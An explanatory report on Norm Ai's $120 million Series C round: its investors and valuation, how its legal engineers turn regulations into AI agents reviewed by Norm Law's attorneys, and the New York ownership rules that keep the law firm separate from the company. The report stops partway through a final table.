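# Norm Ai's $120 Million Funding Round and Its Affiliated Law Firm

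## Which company raised the $120 million, and on what terms?

Norm Ai announced on 7 July 2026 that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion. The New York company builds artificial intelligence for legal work and for compliance, which means checking that a business follows the rules that apply to it. John Nay founded the company in July 2023, and its legal name is Nomos Ai Inc. Most companies in this market sell software to lawyers, but Norm Ai also has an affiliated law firm, Norm Law LLP, which takes on clients and uses Norm Ai's software to do much of the legal work under the supervision of senior attorneys.

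The software consists of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. They are built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent-powered compliance automation startup Norm Ai raises $48M* (2025) described how the agents work in Norm Ai's original compliance product. An employee submits a document, such as a marketing piece, and the agents check it for rule violations, explain any problem and suggest a change. If the employee approves the change, the agents make it.

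Large organisations get legal work done by in-house lawyers, who are their employees, and by outside counsel, which are independent law firms typically hired for a big transaction, a lawsuit or a specialised question. Norm Ai sells its agents to in-house teams, and Norm Law works as outside counsel. In the funding announcement by Norm Ai (2026), Matt Harris, a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Bain Capital, said that Bain Capital uses Norm Ai's software to run regulated workflows internally and Norm Law to represent it in deals.

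Norm Ai and Norm Law are also different kinds of legal entity. Norm Ai is a Delaware corporation, which can sell shares to outside investors. Norm Law, which launched in November 2025, is a limited liability partnership (LLP), a common form for American law firms in which the partners own the firm together. Partners are ordinarily not personally liable for the firm's debts or a colleague's malpractice, but they remain liable for their own mistakes. The details vary by state.

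Nay had worked in research and finance before starting the company. According to the legal technology site LawNext, he spent more than a decade studying the intersection of AI and law, most recently as a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, and taught the first AI course at New York University's law school. He also founded Brooklyn Investment Group, an investment platform that used AI, and was its first chief executive and later its chairman. Nuveen, the asset management arm of the retirement-fund company TIAA, bought Brooklyn. TIAA has backed Norm Ai since 2024, so at least one investor already knew Nay's work well.

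Investors in 2026 were valuing a considerably broader business than the one they first funded. In January 2024 Nay told Bloomberg Law, for its article *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024), that he wanted to focus on public law and regulation and leave out private law and contracts. Norm Law's partners now include specialists in mergers and real estate, where most of the work involves contracts.

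### The Series C round

A young company that wants to grow faster than its income allows can create new shares and sell them. Start-ups usually do this in rounds, a year or two apart. The first substantial round is called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. The letters mark the order and have no legal force. By its Series C, a company normally has paying customers and wants money to expand. One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price per share, and the others buy at that price. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by its total number of shares.

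Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm and the first institutional investor in OpenAI, led Norm Ai's Series C. Norm Ai named ten other participants:

- the asset managers Blackstone and Vanguard
- the investment firms Bain Capital Ventures, Craft Ventures and Coatue
- the insurer New York Life, and TIAA
- Tony James, a former president of Blackstone
- Jeff Hammes, a former chairman of the law firm Kirkland & Ellis
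- the law firm Fenwick

Most of these investors had backed Norm Ai before. LawNext reported that the round was Khosla's first investment in the company and that, apart from Fenwick, the other seven institutions were returning investors. James had previously invested through his family office, which took part in the Series A. Fenwick both invested in the Series C and represented Norm Ai on it, a long-standing practice among law firms that advise technology start-ups.

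Some of the investors are also customers. Blackstone's head of legal AI, Kurt Chauviere, said in the announcement that his firm was increasing its use of Norm, and Bain Capital uses both the software and the law firm. A customer that invests has presumably seen the product work, but its public praise also helps a company it partly owns. The same caution applies to Samir Kaul of Khosla, who said that regulated institutions will not hand work to AI until they trust it, and that some of the most demanding already rely on Norm Ai.

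A regulatory filing confirms the amount. A US company that sells shares privately must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a short notice, called a Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. *Nomos AI completes $120 million equity offering under Rule 506(b)* (edgar.tools, 2026), a summary of Norm Ai's notice, gives the date of the first sale as 9 June 2026, the filing date as 24 June and the total as $119,999,209. It lists the number of investors as 19, eight more than the company named. Some of the eight may be separate funds belonging to the named firms, because large investors often buy through several funds. Rule 506(b), the exemption in the title, lets a company sell shares privately without the detailed disclosures required for a public offering. A Form D does not include a valuation, so the $1.2 billion figure comes only from the company and its investors.

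Norm Ai said it would use the money to hire faster, add practice areas, and further develop its supervisory agents. It did not say how it would divide the $120 million among the three.

The hiring is for both Norm Ai and Norm Law. *Norm AI tar in mer pengar* (Gräsberg, 2026), a Swedish account of Nay's interview with Law.com, put the staff at more than 200 and reported plans to recruit lawyers and engineers. Nay said the new senior attorneys would help build the agents and would then also work at Norm Law, supervising those agents and advising clients. Legaltech News' *Norm Ai Announces $120M Series C Including Investment From Fenwick, Ex-Kirkland Chair* (2026) said the funds were earmarked for hiring at Norm Law and expanding its practice groups (teams that each specialize in a field of law). The firm opened an office in Washington in August, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law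 Opens DC Office* (2026).

Supervisory agents are AI agents that check the work or conduct of other AI agents against legal and company rules. The Next Web's *Norm Ai raises $120M at a $1.2B valuation to build AI-native law* gave the example of a company whose own agent gives investment advice, which Norm Ai's technology checks for compliance. The customers for supervisory agents are businesses that deploy their own AI, and they don't have to be buying legal services.

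### What the $1.2 billion figure means

The investors' share depends on whether $1.2 billion was the company's value before the investment ("pre-money") or after it ("post-money"). If it was the post-money value, the investors received 120/1,200 of the company, or 10%, and the existing shares were worth $1.08 billion. If it was the pre-money value, the company was worth $1.32 billion after the investment, and the investors received 120/1,320, or about 9.1%.

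Norm Ai's announcement does not specify whether the $1.2 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *Norm Ai完成1.2亿美元C轮融资，投后估值达12亿美元，服务客户资管超30万亿* (2026) calls it post-money, but the item is labeled as AI-generated from third-party data, which makes it weak evidence. Dotson (2026), in *Norm Ai nabs $120M at $1.2B valuation*, wrote that the funding brought the valuation to $1.2 billion, which also suggests a post-money figure. Start-ups also tend to announce the post-money number because it is larger. The investors therefore probably bought 10% of the company, though this is unconfirmed.

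Either way, the investors paid $120 million for roughly a tenth of the company, and the $1.2 billion valuation comes from applying their price per share to all the company's shares. Venture investors also usually receive preferred shares, which let them recover their money before founders and employees are paid if the company sells for a low price. This makes a preferred share worth more than an ordinary one, so a valuation that prices every share alike will be somewhat too high. Norm Ai did not announce what rights came with the Series C shares.

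Norm Ai did not announce its revenue either. The largest number in the announcement, $30 trillion, is the total value of the assets its clients manage, a figure that has since risen to $35 trillion on the company's home page, *Agentic Law*. The total reflects the clients' size but not how much they spend with Norm Ai, because an asset manager with a trillion dollars adds a trillion whether it has bought one small subscription or rebuilt its whole legal department around the product.

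### Earlier rounds

The Series C was nearly as large as everything Norm Ai had raised before it. The table compares the sum of the announced rounds with the total that the company or the press reported at the time.

| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead or sole investor | Sum of announced rounds | Total stated at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Seed | $11.1 million | Coatue | $11.1 million | – |
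| June 2024 | Series A | $27 million | Coatue | $38.1 million | more than $38 million |
| March 2025 | No letter given | $48 million | Coatue | $86.1 million | $87 million |
| November 2025 | Single investment | $50 million | Blackstone | $136.1 million | more than $140 million |
| July 2026 | Series C | $120 million | Khosla Ventures | $256.1 million | more than $260 million |

The sources support the first two rounds. Norm Ai (2024) announced the seed round on 23 January 2024, and Fenwick, which handled the transaction, gives the same amount and investors. The Series A is harder to date. The announcement by Norm Ai (2025) now carries a date of September 2025 on the company's website, but its text must be older, because it describes $38 million raised over the previous 11 months, and 11 months from the founding in July 2023 is June 2024. Citi's *Investing in Norm Ai to Transform Regulatory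 Compliance with Generative AI*, written when the bank's venture arm joined the round, also fits that date, because it places the investment five months after the company came out of stealth.

The dates given for later rounds vary because companies often announce a round some time after it closes. The timeline on Norm Ai's home page dates the $48 million round to January 2025, two months before the press reported it, and the Series C to June 2026. The $48 million round was presumably the Series B, though the timeline doesn't label it. Blackstone's $50 million investment coincided with the launch of Norm Law.

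The company's claimed totals, in the last column of the table, are higher than the sums of its announced rounds in the column beside it. By July 2026 the announced rounds came to about $256 million, while the company claimed more than $260 million. Coverager's *Norm Ai raises $120 million at $1.2 billion valuation* also gives the $256 million total. No source explains the difference of at least $3.9 million. It did not come from the Series C, because the gap was already that large in November 2025, up from under $1 million in March 2025. Rounding cannot explain it either. Even if the seed, Series A, March and Blackstone figures were all rounded down as far as possible, the actual amounts would total less than $138 million, which is still below the company's November claim.

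The most likely cause is a small investment that Norm Ai received between March and November 2025 and never announced separately. The one hint of this is that LawNext, reporting on the Blackstone investment that November, listed the financiers Henry Kravis and Philippe Laffont among the company's individual backers. Neither name appears in the seed or Series A announcements, or in SiliconANGLE's March list of investors. Personal investments by such financiers could easily reach a few million dollars, but this is a guess, and the sum is too small to affect an assessment of the company.

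### Which company the investors own

The $120 million all went toward shares in Norm Ai, not a stake in Norm Law. The SEC notice lists Nomos AI, Inc. as the issuer, and Artificial Lawyer's *Norm Ai Raises $120m at $1.2 Bn Valuation* (2026) observed that the cash goes to the technology company and not to the law firm. Blackstone's earlier $50 million investment was also in Norm Ai, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Sidley Leader Embraces ‘Future,’ Joining AI Law Firm*. Press accounts sometimes fail to distinguish the company from the law firm. The Next Web, for example, wrote that Norm Ai runs its own law firm.

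Norm Law is separate from Norm Ai partly because most US states forbid non-lawyers to own any part of a law firm. Khosla, Blackstone and Norm Ai's other investors therefore have no direct claim on what Norm Law's clients pay. They gain from the firm's success only to the extent that it makes Norm Ai more valuable, either through payments for the technology or because experienced lawyers improve the agents by using and correcting them every day.

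## How do Norm Ai and Norm Law divide the work between software and lawyers?

AI agents do the first pass on much of Norm Law's work, and licensed attorneys then review it, advise the client and sign off on the work. John Nay described the staffing in AI and the Future of Law's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?*, a July 2026 podcast interview. Legal engineers, who are lawyers by training, build and test the agents full time. Software and AI engineers supply the infrastructure. Norm Law's attorneys, who range from senior associates to partners with decades of experience, practise law and pass on what they know to the legal engineers.

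The legal engineers work for Norm Ai, which gives no legal advice, so they do not advise anyone. Healy (2026), the company's head of legal engineering, calls them "non-practicing lawyers". When an in-house team buys Norm Ai's software without hiring Norm Law, its own staff make the final decisions.

### How a rule becomes an agent

Most legal engineers join from other law firms at about the level of a fifth-year associate, Nay said, and almost none have written much code. They spend several weeks learning how language models work and how to use Norm Ai's tools, and they must earn a certificate before they build anything for a client. Healy wrote that the curriculum changes every month. The company had more than 30 attorneys in October 2025, and Nay (2026), in *legal quants on wall st*, put the number of legal engineers at 50 the following April.

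Legal engineers start with a text, such as a regulation or a company's advertising policy. They split it into questions small enough to answer one at a time and arrange them in a decision tree, where each answer determines the next question. In a lecture summarised in Vanderbilt Law School's *Converting Regulations into AI Agents*, Nay said that many legal standards are too nuanced for traditional code to capture. Code can confirm that an advertisement contains a date, for instance, but not that its description of risk is fair. For questions that code can't answer, the agent sends the passage to a language model along with guidance that lawyers wrote in advance. After working through the tree, the agent reports whether the document complies.

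SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Norm Ai had created its own programming language for these trees. The company also made the Legal Engineering Automation Platform (LEAP), which let lawyers build them without writing code. With LEAP, a legal expert builds the agent directly. Nay argued that this avoids much of the translation that normally happens when the expert explains a rule to a software engineer, who then writes the program.

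According to Norm Ai's (2025) account of the job, the agents also explain every determination they make. The tree lets a reviewer see which question a document failed and go straight to the relevant passage.

A long tree also gives an agent many chances to be wrong. Healy wrote that the early agents had hundreds of components. If a document has to pass 100 questions and the agent answers each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% accuracy per question, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures are only a guide, because real trees skip questions that don't apply to a document and real errors tend to cluster, but they show why testing individual questions matters so much.

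At Norm Ai, anyone who changes the representation of a public rule must submit the change to another certified legal engineer. According to Healy, legal engineers have since late 2024 also designed evaluations that compare an agent's results across language models and clients. Nay wrote that the engineers test agents against their own knowledge and that of Norm Law's partners before the agents go into use. This last test measures whether an agent agrees with the lawyers who built it. That is useful where the law is clear, but where good lawyers disagree, an agent can pass by sharing its builders' opinion.

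The legal engineer then adds the client's own standards. Healy's example is a provision of the SEC's marketing rule that requires investment advisers' advertisements to present any specific investment advice they have given in a fair and balanced way. The agent applies a "base" layer, which holds the general legal analysis, and a "client specific" layer, which holds one company's interpretation, appetite for risk and internal guidelines. Norm Ai can reuse the base for every client, so it does the expensive general analysis only once.

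After release, legal engineers monitor the agent's performance and keep it current. On a typical day, as Norm Ai describes it, they start by checking for new material from regulators, including the SEC and FINRA, which oversees brokers. They also meet with a client to hear feedback on the agents, and they spend most of the remaining time building new rules.

The method began with the no-code decision tree, which may now be only one part of it. In late 2025 legal engineers began using AI coding tools, and Healy wrote that they now work in the same development environments as software engineers. They build web applications, agents that connect to email, and chains of agents in which each agent handles part of a longer analysis.

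LEAP is proprietary. Norm Ai's technology page, *We build the interface between law and AI*, states that attorneys build, test and refine every agent before deployment, but it describes no tests and reports no results. The company's accounts of legal engineering also omit which language models it uses, what score an agent must reach before release, and how often lawyers overrule an agent. An outsider can therefore follow the steps but can't judge how well Norm Ai carries them out.

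### An illustration: checking an advertisement against the marketing rule

The following example is an illustration. The asset manager and its flyer are fictional, and the division of labour is a reading of the rule and not a record of how Norm Ai's product behaves. The manager wants to send wealthy individuals a one-page flyer about a portfolio of shares. It makes four claims:

- The portfolio returned 9% a year over ten years before fees, and 8.5% after fees.
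- A trade magazine named the firm "Top Manager 2025".
- The firm bought shares in a certain chipmaker before the price tripled.
- The firm's AI system reads every company report on the day it comes out.

| Claim | What an agent can settle from the flyer | What needs a lawyer's judgement or outside facts |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Whether the after-fee return is as prominent as the before-fee return and covers the same period; whether one-, five- and ten-year returns all appear | Whether the fees used in the calculation mislead new clients |
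| Award | Whether the flyer gives the award's date, the period it covers, who gave it and a statement about payment | Whether the firm paid for it; whether the survey behind it was fair |
| Chipmaker | Whether the flyer mentions a past investment, and whether it mentions any that lost money | Whether the presentation is fair and balanced |
| AI system | Whether the claim is a factual one that needs evidence | Whether the firm has the evidence, and whether it supports the claim |

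The agent would find one clear fault in the returns: the flyer gives only a ten-year figure, and the rule generally requires one- and five-year figures too for a portfolio like this. The fees are harder to assess. Suppose the firm calculated the 8.5% return using the 0.5% annual fee that past clients paid, but new clients will pay 1%. Over ten years, $100,000 grows to about $226,000 at 8.5% a year and about $216,000 at 8%, so a reader who expects 8.5% would overestimate the result by about $10,000.

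Many advisers read a footnote in the SEC's original release as requiring them to recalculate past returns with the higher fee, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC drops new marketing rule guidance for testimonials, net-performance modeling*. SEC staff rejected that reading in guidance that Katten's *Marketing Rule Relief For Investment Advisers* (2026) dates to 15 January 2026. They said that whether the lower fee breaks the rule depends on "all of the facts and circumstances" of the advertisement, including its disclosures. An agent built on the strict reading would have failed the flyer automatically. After the guidance, its legal engineer would have had to replace the question that failed the flyer with one that sends the flyer, the two fees and the wording of any disclosure to a lawyer.

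An agent lacks some of the facts it needs to check the award. An adviser that advertises a rating must disclose its date, the period it covers, who gave it and whether the adviser paid, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC Marketing Rule*. The adviser also needs a reasonable basis for believing that the survey behind the rating made favourable and unfavourable answers equally easy to give. An agent can detect that the flyer has no statement about payment, but it can't check the invoice or the survey unless somebody supplies them. The SEC has brought cases over missing disclosures of this kind. The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Charges Robo-Adviser with Marketing Rule Violations* describes an automated investment adviser that ran paid endorsements from professional athletes without the required disclosures. An agent could have recognised the endorsements, but only the company's records would have shown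 that the athletes were paid.

The claim about the AI system is similar. Thomson Reuters cites Delphia, an adviser that told clients its investment algorithms drew on their data. During an SEC audit in July 2021, Delphia admitted that it had never used the data in that way. The wording of its advertisements would not have revealed this. SEC examiners presume that an adviser had no reasonable basis for a claim if it can't produce evidence, so an agent could usefully demand a supporting document for every factual claim. A person would still have to read the document and decide whether it was enough.

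The sentence about the chipmaker falls under the provision in Healy's example. It mentions one successful investment and no failures, which looks one-sided, but a lawyer might accept it if it appeared beside a list of the portfolio's other purchases. The client's own layer could remove the need for that judgement. If the manager's policy bans any mention of individual shares in advertising, the agent only has to find the chipmaker's name and reject the sentence. Such a strict policy would also block some advertisements that the law allows.

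An overly cautious agent creates extra work. RegTech Analyst's *SEC marketing rule FAQs* reports a complaint by Zeidler Group, which sells a competing review tool, that some compliance systems raise too many false alarms and slow down marketing teams and reviewers without protecting investors any better. The problem is plausible for any system that runs each document through a long list of questions, though Zeidler has a commercial interest in raising it.

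### From compliance software to a law firm

Norm Ai's first agents did checks of this kind for compliance departments. Citi wrote that the agents reviewed content for asset managers, broker-dealers and insurance companies. An early Norm Ai product page, *Regulation-aware AI agents purpose-built for compliance teams*, also advertised comparing and adjusting disclosures.

Blackstone was one of these customers. Its legal and compliance group used the software to review regulated content, and its chief legal officer, John Finley, called the results highly impactful. When Norm Ai launched Norm Law in November 2025, LawSites, LawNext's blog, reported that Blackstone and Norm Ai were working together to shape the new firm's services for Blackstone's use. Bloomberg Law later wrote that Blackstone's in-house lawyers were collaborating on the firm's development. As well as being an investor, Blackstone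 therefore used the software, helped design the legal service and was in effect its first client. These overlapping roles raise questions about conflicts of interest.

Nay told Bloomberg Law that conversations with users of the software had given him confidence in the idea of a law firm. He would not say how many clients the firm had. In the July podcast he named two, Blackstone and Coatue. Bain Capital is also a client. All three are investors in Norm Ai, so their business is weak evidence of demand among institutions with no stake in the firm's success.

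Nay's main argument for having a law firm is that it improves the software. Norm Law's attorneys use the agents on live matters and work with the people who can correct them, a feedback loop that Nay wrote "pure tech companies lack". A company that only sells tools learns only what its customers choose to report. Having a firm also lets the agents learn from clients' past deals. Nay says an agent trained this way stays and improves with each new deal, whereas an ordinary firm loses much of its knowledge of a client's preferences when an associate who knows them leaves.

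Legal work for clients is harder to automate than compliance review. A compliance agent compares a finished document with a fixed set of rules. A lawyer on a deal also has to draft, negotiate and decide which risks the client should accept, and nobody can write down all the relevant questions in advance. Nay's example of an agent working on a deal is close to the original product. The agent checks incoming documents against a standard form, the term sheet and the client's playbook, which sets out the terms the client usually accepts. Bob Ambrogi of LawSites asked at the launch whether legal engineering would work outside financial services. The practices Norm Law has since opened mostly serve investment firms, so the question is still open.

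The company's plans have grown beyond law. By October 2026 its home page, which now uses the shorter name Norm, described its business as building AI-native professional services firms and the technology behind them. In a note on the "About" page, the founder calls Norm Law the ideal place to refine the platform before using it in neighbouring professions, because competing with the 20 largest American law firms is such a demanding test. The note does not name those professions.

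### Norm Law's lawyers and practices

Norm Law has mainly hired experienced lawyers from large firms. Its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, joined in January 2026 after 35 years at Sidley Austin, which Norm Law (2026) described as the world's sixth-largest law firm by revenue. He chaired Sidley's executive committee from 2018 to April 2025, while the firm's annual revenue grew from about $2 billion to $4 billion. He stepped down under a rule that the chair must leave the post after turning 65. At Norm Law, he also heads the investment funds and regulatory practice, and his job includes recruiting lawyers and selling the idea to clients.

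The table lists other partners whose previous employers the announcements give.

| Announced in 2026 | Partner | Role when hired | Came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | David Sorin | Head of private equity and venture capital | Brown Rudnick |
| January | Mike Rupe | Head of private credit and business development | Cadwalader |
| By early May | Bill Mone | Head of private equity | Ropes & Gray |
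| May | Jay Baris | Partner, investment funds | Sidley Austin |
| May | Sam Lipson | Co-head of emerging companies and venture capital | Pillsbury |
| May | Justin Rattigan | Co-head of emerging companies and venture capital | Bain Capital Ventures |
| August | Lindsey Savage | Partner, technology transactions | Blackstone |
| After the July funding round | Ben Nager | Head of state securities filings | Sidley Austin |

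Sidley, Schmidtberger's old firm, has been the largest source of Norm Law's hires. Baris, whose arrival Norm Law (2026) announced in May, had been a partner and later senior counsel there. Nay said that Alan Weil, formerly Sidley's global head of real estate, had joined too. In July, Norm Law hired another former Sidley partner as its head of tax (Perez, 2026). Nager brought two Sidley colleagues with him. At least seven people have now come from Sidley, including Schmidtberger, the chairman. These hires bring skill and contacts, but they also suggest that Norm Law still relies heavily on Schmidtberger's network.

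Other partners come from the client side. In May, Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Norm Law* that Rattigan was the top lawyer at Bain Capital Ventures when he and Lipson joined to start the practice for young companies and their investors. Savage had run commercial contracts at Blackstone. Lawyers who have worked inside such institutions know what their in-house teams want from outside counsel.

In July 2026 Nay listed agents in development for real estate deals and finance, the formation of private funds, mutual funds and other registered funds, private equity, venture capital, and SEC regulation. The firm does not focus on what Nay called bet-the-company work, meaning matters on which a client's survival may depend, and he mentioned no disputes practice when the hosts asked about one. The chosen fields suit the technology because fund documents and financings follow familiar patterns, which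 lets a legal engineer reuse most of an agent from one matter to the next.

A Legal AI Committee of four also guides Norm Law:

- Ben Lawsky, former head of the New York Department of Financial Services
- Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner
- Dan Berkovitz, a former SEC general counsel and former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission
- Tom Glocer, a former chief executive of Thomson Reuters

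Lawsky and Paredes also work with Norm Ai's legal engineers. Their experience should help the firm anticipate what regulators will object to, but neither Norm Ai nor Norm Law has explained the committee's powers, including whether it can stop the firm from using an agent.

The Washington office opened in August with four partners: Lipson, Rattigan, Savage and Katelyn Kimber, a private funds lawyer. In the announcement, which LawFuel reprinted, Nay said that a larger presence in the city would bring the company closer to where many of the rules are made. Built In London's *Norm Law*, a profile on a recruitment site, lists 65 employees and shows the firm hiring in London. Even if that figure is somewhat out of date, Norm Law is much smaller than the firms it wants to compete with.

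### What senior attorneys do when they supervise agents

Nay describes a hypothetical deal in which the other side's documents arrive at midnight. An AI agent immediately starts comparing them with the client's usual terms and has a list of issues ready by 12:35. An attorney later reads the results, decides which issues matter, advises the client and negotiates. A copilot, an AI assistant that a lawyer prompts step by step, would not start until the lawyer prompted it.

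The division is especially clear in Nager's practice, which deals with state securities laws, known as "blue sky" laws. A fund that sells its shares or interests privately across the United States must usually notify state regulators as well as the SEC, and each state sets its own forms, fees and deadlines. According to Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Adds Ben Nager, Shelley Azizi, And Jack McCann*, Norm Ai's software holds the requirements for each jurisdiction, organises fund and investor information, tracks upcoming deadlines and flags anything missing or inconsistent. The attorneys interpret the law, answer legal questions and complete the filings. Software can easily track 50 sets of deadlines, which is tedious work for people, but deciding whether an unusual sale needs a filing at all can take a specialist.

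Supervision also includes improving the agents. Norm Ai and Norm Law share offices at One World Trade Center, where a partner might meet with a legal engineer to plan how an agent should handle a type of transaction. The partner would explain which clauses to look for and what a good answer looks like, and the engineer would build the agent. Pulse 2.0's *Norm Law Appoints Bill Mone As Head Of Private Equity* lists this kind of collaboration as part of Mone's job, along with advising clients. Norm Law's attorneys now go through the same training as legal engineers, according to Healy. Nay said that partners can spend more time on strategic advice than they could at a large firm because they manage fewer teams of associates.

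A licensed attorney reviews and approves everything before it goes to a client. The savings and safety of this arrangement depend on how closely the attorney reads. Rereading every source document saves only the time that the first draft would have taken, while reading only the passages that the agent flagged saves far more but won't catch problems that the agent missed. Nay says Norm Ai can measure what an agent does well and where it fails, so attorneys need not recheck everything. This is reasonable if the measurements are good, which makes the reliability of legal AI central to the firm's case. Norm Law has not published how long its attorneys spend on review or how often they change an agent's work. Healy wrote that Norm Ai's agents also review work for the firm's attorneys.

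### Six legal engineers move to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer

In November 2026, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (HSF Kramer), an international law firm with about 2,700 lawyers, hired six of Norm Ai's legal engineers. They were due to start from December and would adapt the firm's AI tools, redesign its processes, build workflows for agents, and train colleagues and clients (Lagonsin, 2026, *Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer hires six legal engineers*). Nay counted 50 legal engineers at Norm Ai in April, so the six made up 12% of the team, or less if it had grown since. Neither report of the move explains why they left.

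HSF Kramer decided to recruit a ready-made team even though it already had more than 350 people in its AI and digital group, which suggests that lawyers who have built working agents are hard to find. Stenlund (2026), in *Advokatjätte värvar AI-specialister*, notes that legal engineers often combine a legal education and experience at a law firm or regulator with technical knowledge, and few people have had the chance to acquire both. The shortage may not last, because Norm Ai has shown that a mid-level associate with no programming background can qualify after several weeks of training, and a large law firm has hundreds of such associates. Experience with agents that clients use takes longer to gain, and that is probably what HSF Kramer wanted.

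The move also suggests that much of the skill is portable. The six can still break legal work into steps, instruct a language model, test the results and recognise where it fails, even though they cannot take LEAP with them and their new employer uses different software. HSF Kramer's *Our AI and digitalisation journey* (2026) describes a strategic partnership with Legora, a Swedish company whose AI platform the firm has rolled out to all its staff. Norm Ai's switch to coding tools in late 2025 has probably made its engineers easier to hire away, because those tools resemble the ones other companies use, whereas expertise in LEAP was of little use elsewhere.

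Norm Ai keeps the agents that the six helped build and the layers that hold each client's preferences. Losing the six should therefore disrupt its clients less than losing six experienced associates would disrupt an ordinary firm's clients, provided that enough people remain who understand the agents and can update them when the law changes. The greater risk is that former employees help a much larger firm build comparable agents, especially as better language models and coding tools make this easier.

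## How can a company with outside investors have a law firm?

New York law firms cannot have outside investors, so Norm Law is a separate entity from Norm Ai, which has them, and the two work together under a contract. Clients pay the law firm for legal work, and in arrangements like this the law firm pays the company a fee for technology and services. Rule 5.4, the professional rule behind the separation, permits such a fee but restricts how the two sides may calculate it and how much say the company may have over the lawyers.

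### What Rule 5.4 forbids

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' association, publishes model rules of conduct, and each state adopts its own version. The text in Kansas Courts' *Professional Independence of a Lawyer* stays close to the model. It contains four prohibitions:

- A lawyer or law firm may not share legal fees with a nonlawyer.
- A lawyer may not form a partnership with a nonlawyer if any of the partnership's activities are the practice of law.
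- A lawyer may not let a person who recommends, employs or pays the lawyer direct the lawyer's judgement in serving someone else.
- A lawyer may not practise in a for-profit professional corporation or association if a nonlawyer owns any of it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to control a lawyer's judgement.

The New York City Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 2018-5* (2018) says the ban on sharing fees is meant to remove nonlawyers' incentives to interfere with lawyers' judgement. Someone who receives a percentage of every fee, for example, gains when fees rise and might press the lawyer to overcharge. The official Texas comment, reproduced in the University of Houston Law Center's *Law Firms and Associations*, instead says the bans on fee sharing and partnerships are meant to stop laypeople from soliciting clients for lawyers and to avoid encouraging nonlawyers to practise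 law.

The ban on outside direction protects clients when someone else pays their lawyer. For example, an insurer that hires a lawyer for a policyholder may want a quick, cheap settlement when the policyholder would do better at trial, but the lawyer's duty is still to the policyholder.

Owners can also influence a firm less visibly, by replacing managers or cutting budgets without giving an order about a case. Ownership also affects who is liable for mistakes. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1288* notes that New York law makes the owners of a law firm fully liable for their own misconduct and for that of people they directly supervise. The association's ethics committee reasoned that a trust owning part of a firm would weaken this protection by limiting the owners' liability.

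The most relevant exception to the rule lets a firm include nonlawyer employees in a profit-sharing plan. In New York, the employee's share must depend on the profits of the whole firm or a department, not on the fee from a single case. Norm Law could give a software engineer on its own staff a bonus out of profits, but it could not pay Norm Ai that way, because Norm Ai is a supplier, not an employee.

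### New York's rule, statute and court decision

New York's ownership ban covers any "entity authorized to practice law for profit", according to the New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). That includes limited liability partnerships such as Norm Law. New York also forbids lawyers from letting whoever pays them compromise a client's confidential information.

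Under Rule 5.7, a law firm may be affiliated with a business that sells nonlegal services, but it may not let nonlawyers at that business direct its legal judgement. If customers of the business could reasonably think they are getting a lawyer's services, the affiliated lawyers must also follow the professional rules when providing those services. New York presumes that customers do think so unless the lawyers have told them otherwise in writing. This probably explains the notice on Norm Ai's website that the company does not provide legal advice.

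A separate statute, the New York Judiciary Law's *Corporations and Voluntary Associations Not to Practice Law* (2017), bars corporations from giving legal advice, supplying attorneys or presenting themselves as entitled to do either. A corporation that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $5,000, and the directors and employees who take part commit a misdemeanour, even if they are lawyers.

The statute does let a company give a practising lawyer "information" or "clerical services", as long as the lawyer keeps full responsibility to the client. Norm Ai's work for Norm Law must either fit this exception or fall outside the ban altogether. An agent that lists how a contract differs from a standard form is arguably supplying information, but drafting the contract looks less clerical. The statute also forbids corporations to take payment, directly or indirectly, for preparing leases, mortgages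 and other real estate documents, and Norm Ai is building agents for real estate, among other fields. Review by Norm Law's attorneys therefore matters legally as well as for quality, because it supports the argument that the lawyers prepare the document and the company only helps them.

Jacoby & Meyers, a law firm that aims to serve people of modest means, sued in 2011 to overturn New York's ban on constitutional grounds. It said that wealthy individuals and institutions had offered to invest, while bank loans were too expensive. It argued that more capital would let it improve its technology, lower its fees and help more people, so the ban infringed its First Amendment rights to associate with clients and to bring their grievances to court.

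The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the claim in *Jacoby & Meyers v. The Presiding Justices* (2017). The judges held that these rights belong to clients, or to groups that litigate for their own cause, and not to a firm that practises law as a business. They added that even if the firm had such rights, a marginal increase in the price of legal services would not violate them. New York therefore needed only a rational reason for the ban, and the judges held that preventing third parties from giving lawyers an incentive to neglect their clients' interests was such a reason.

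The decision leaves New York free to keep the ban or repeal it. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the firm would have lowered its fees, so the decision is not evidence that outside money harms clients.

### Following a client's payment

The usual way to combine a law firm with outside capital is a management services organisation (MSO), a company that nonlawyers may own and that supplies the firm with technology, staff or administration for a fee. The model began in medicine, where doctors kept control of diagnosis, treatment and the hiring of medical staff while an investor-owned company ran everything else under a long-term contract. Norm Ai fits the broad definition of an MSO, although its agents work on the legal tasks themselves and the company also sells those agents to other customers.

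Suppose that a law firm of this type completes 200 matters a year and charges $100,000 for each. These numbers are invented, and Norm Law's may be quite different. From each payment:

- $55,000 covers the firm's own salaries, rent and insurance
- $30,000 goes to the technology company
- $15,000 is left as profit for the partners

The technology company spends $25,000 of its $30,000 on engineers and computing and keeps $5,000. Its investors benefit because they own the company. Over the year, the law firm takes in $20 million, pays the company $6 million and makes a profit of $3 million, while the company makes a profit of $1 million.

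The investors have now gained from legal work without owning any of the law firm or sharing its fees, as long as the $6 million doesn't depend on what the firm earns. The table shows four ways to arrive at the same $6 million, and what happens if the firm then raises its prices by 10% for the same work.

| How the firm pays the company | Ordinary year | Prices up 10% | Likely position under Rule 5.4 |
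|---|---|---|---|
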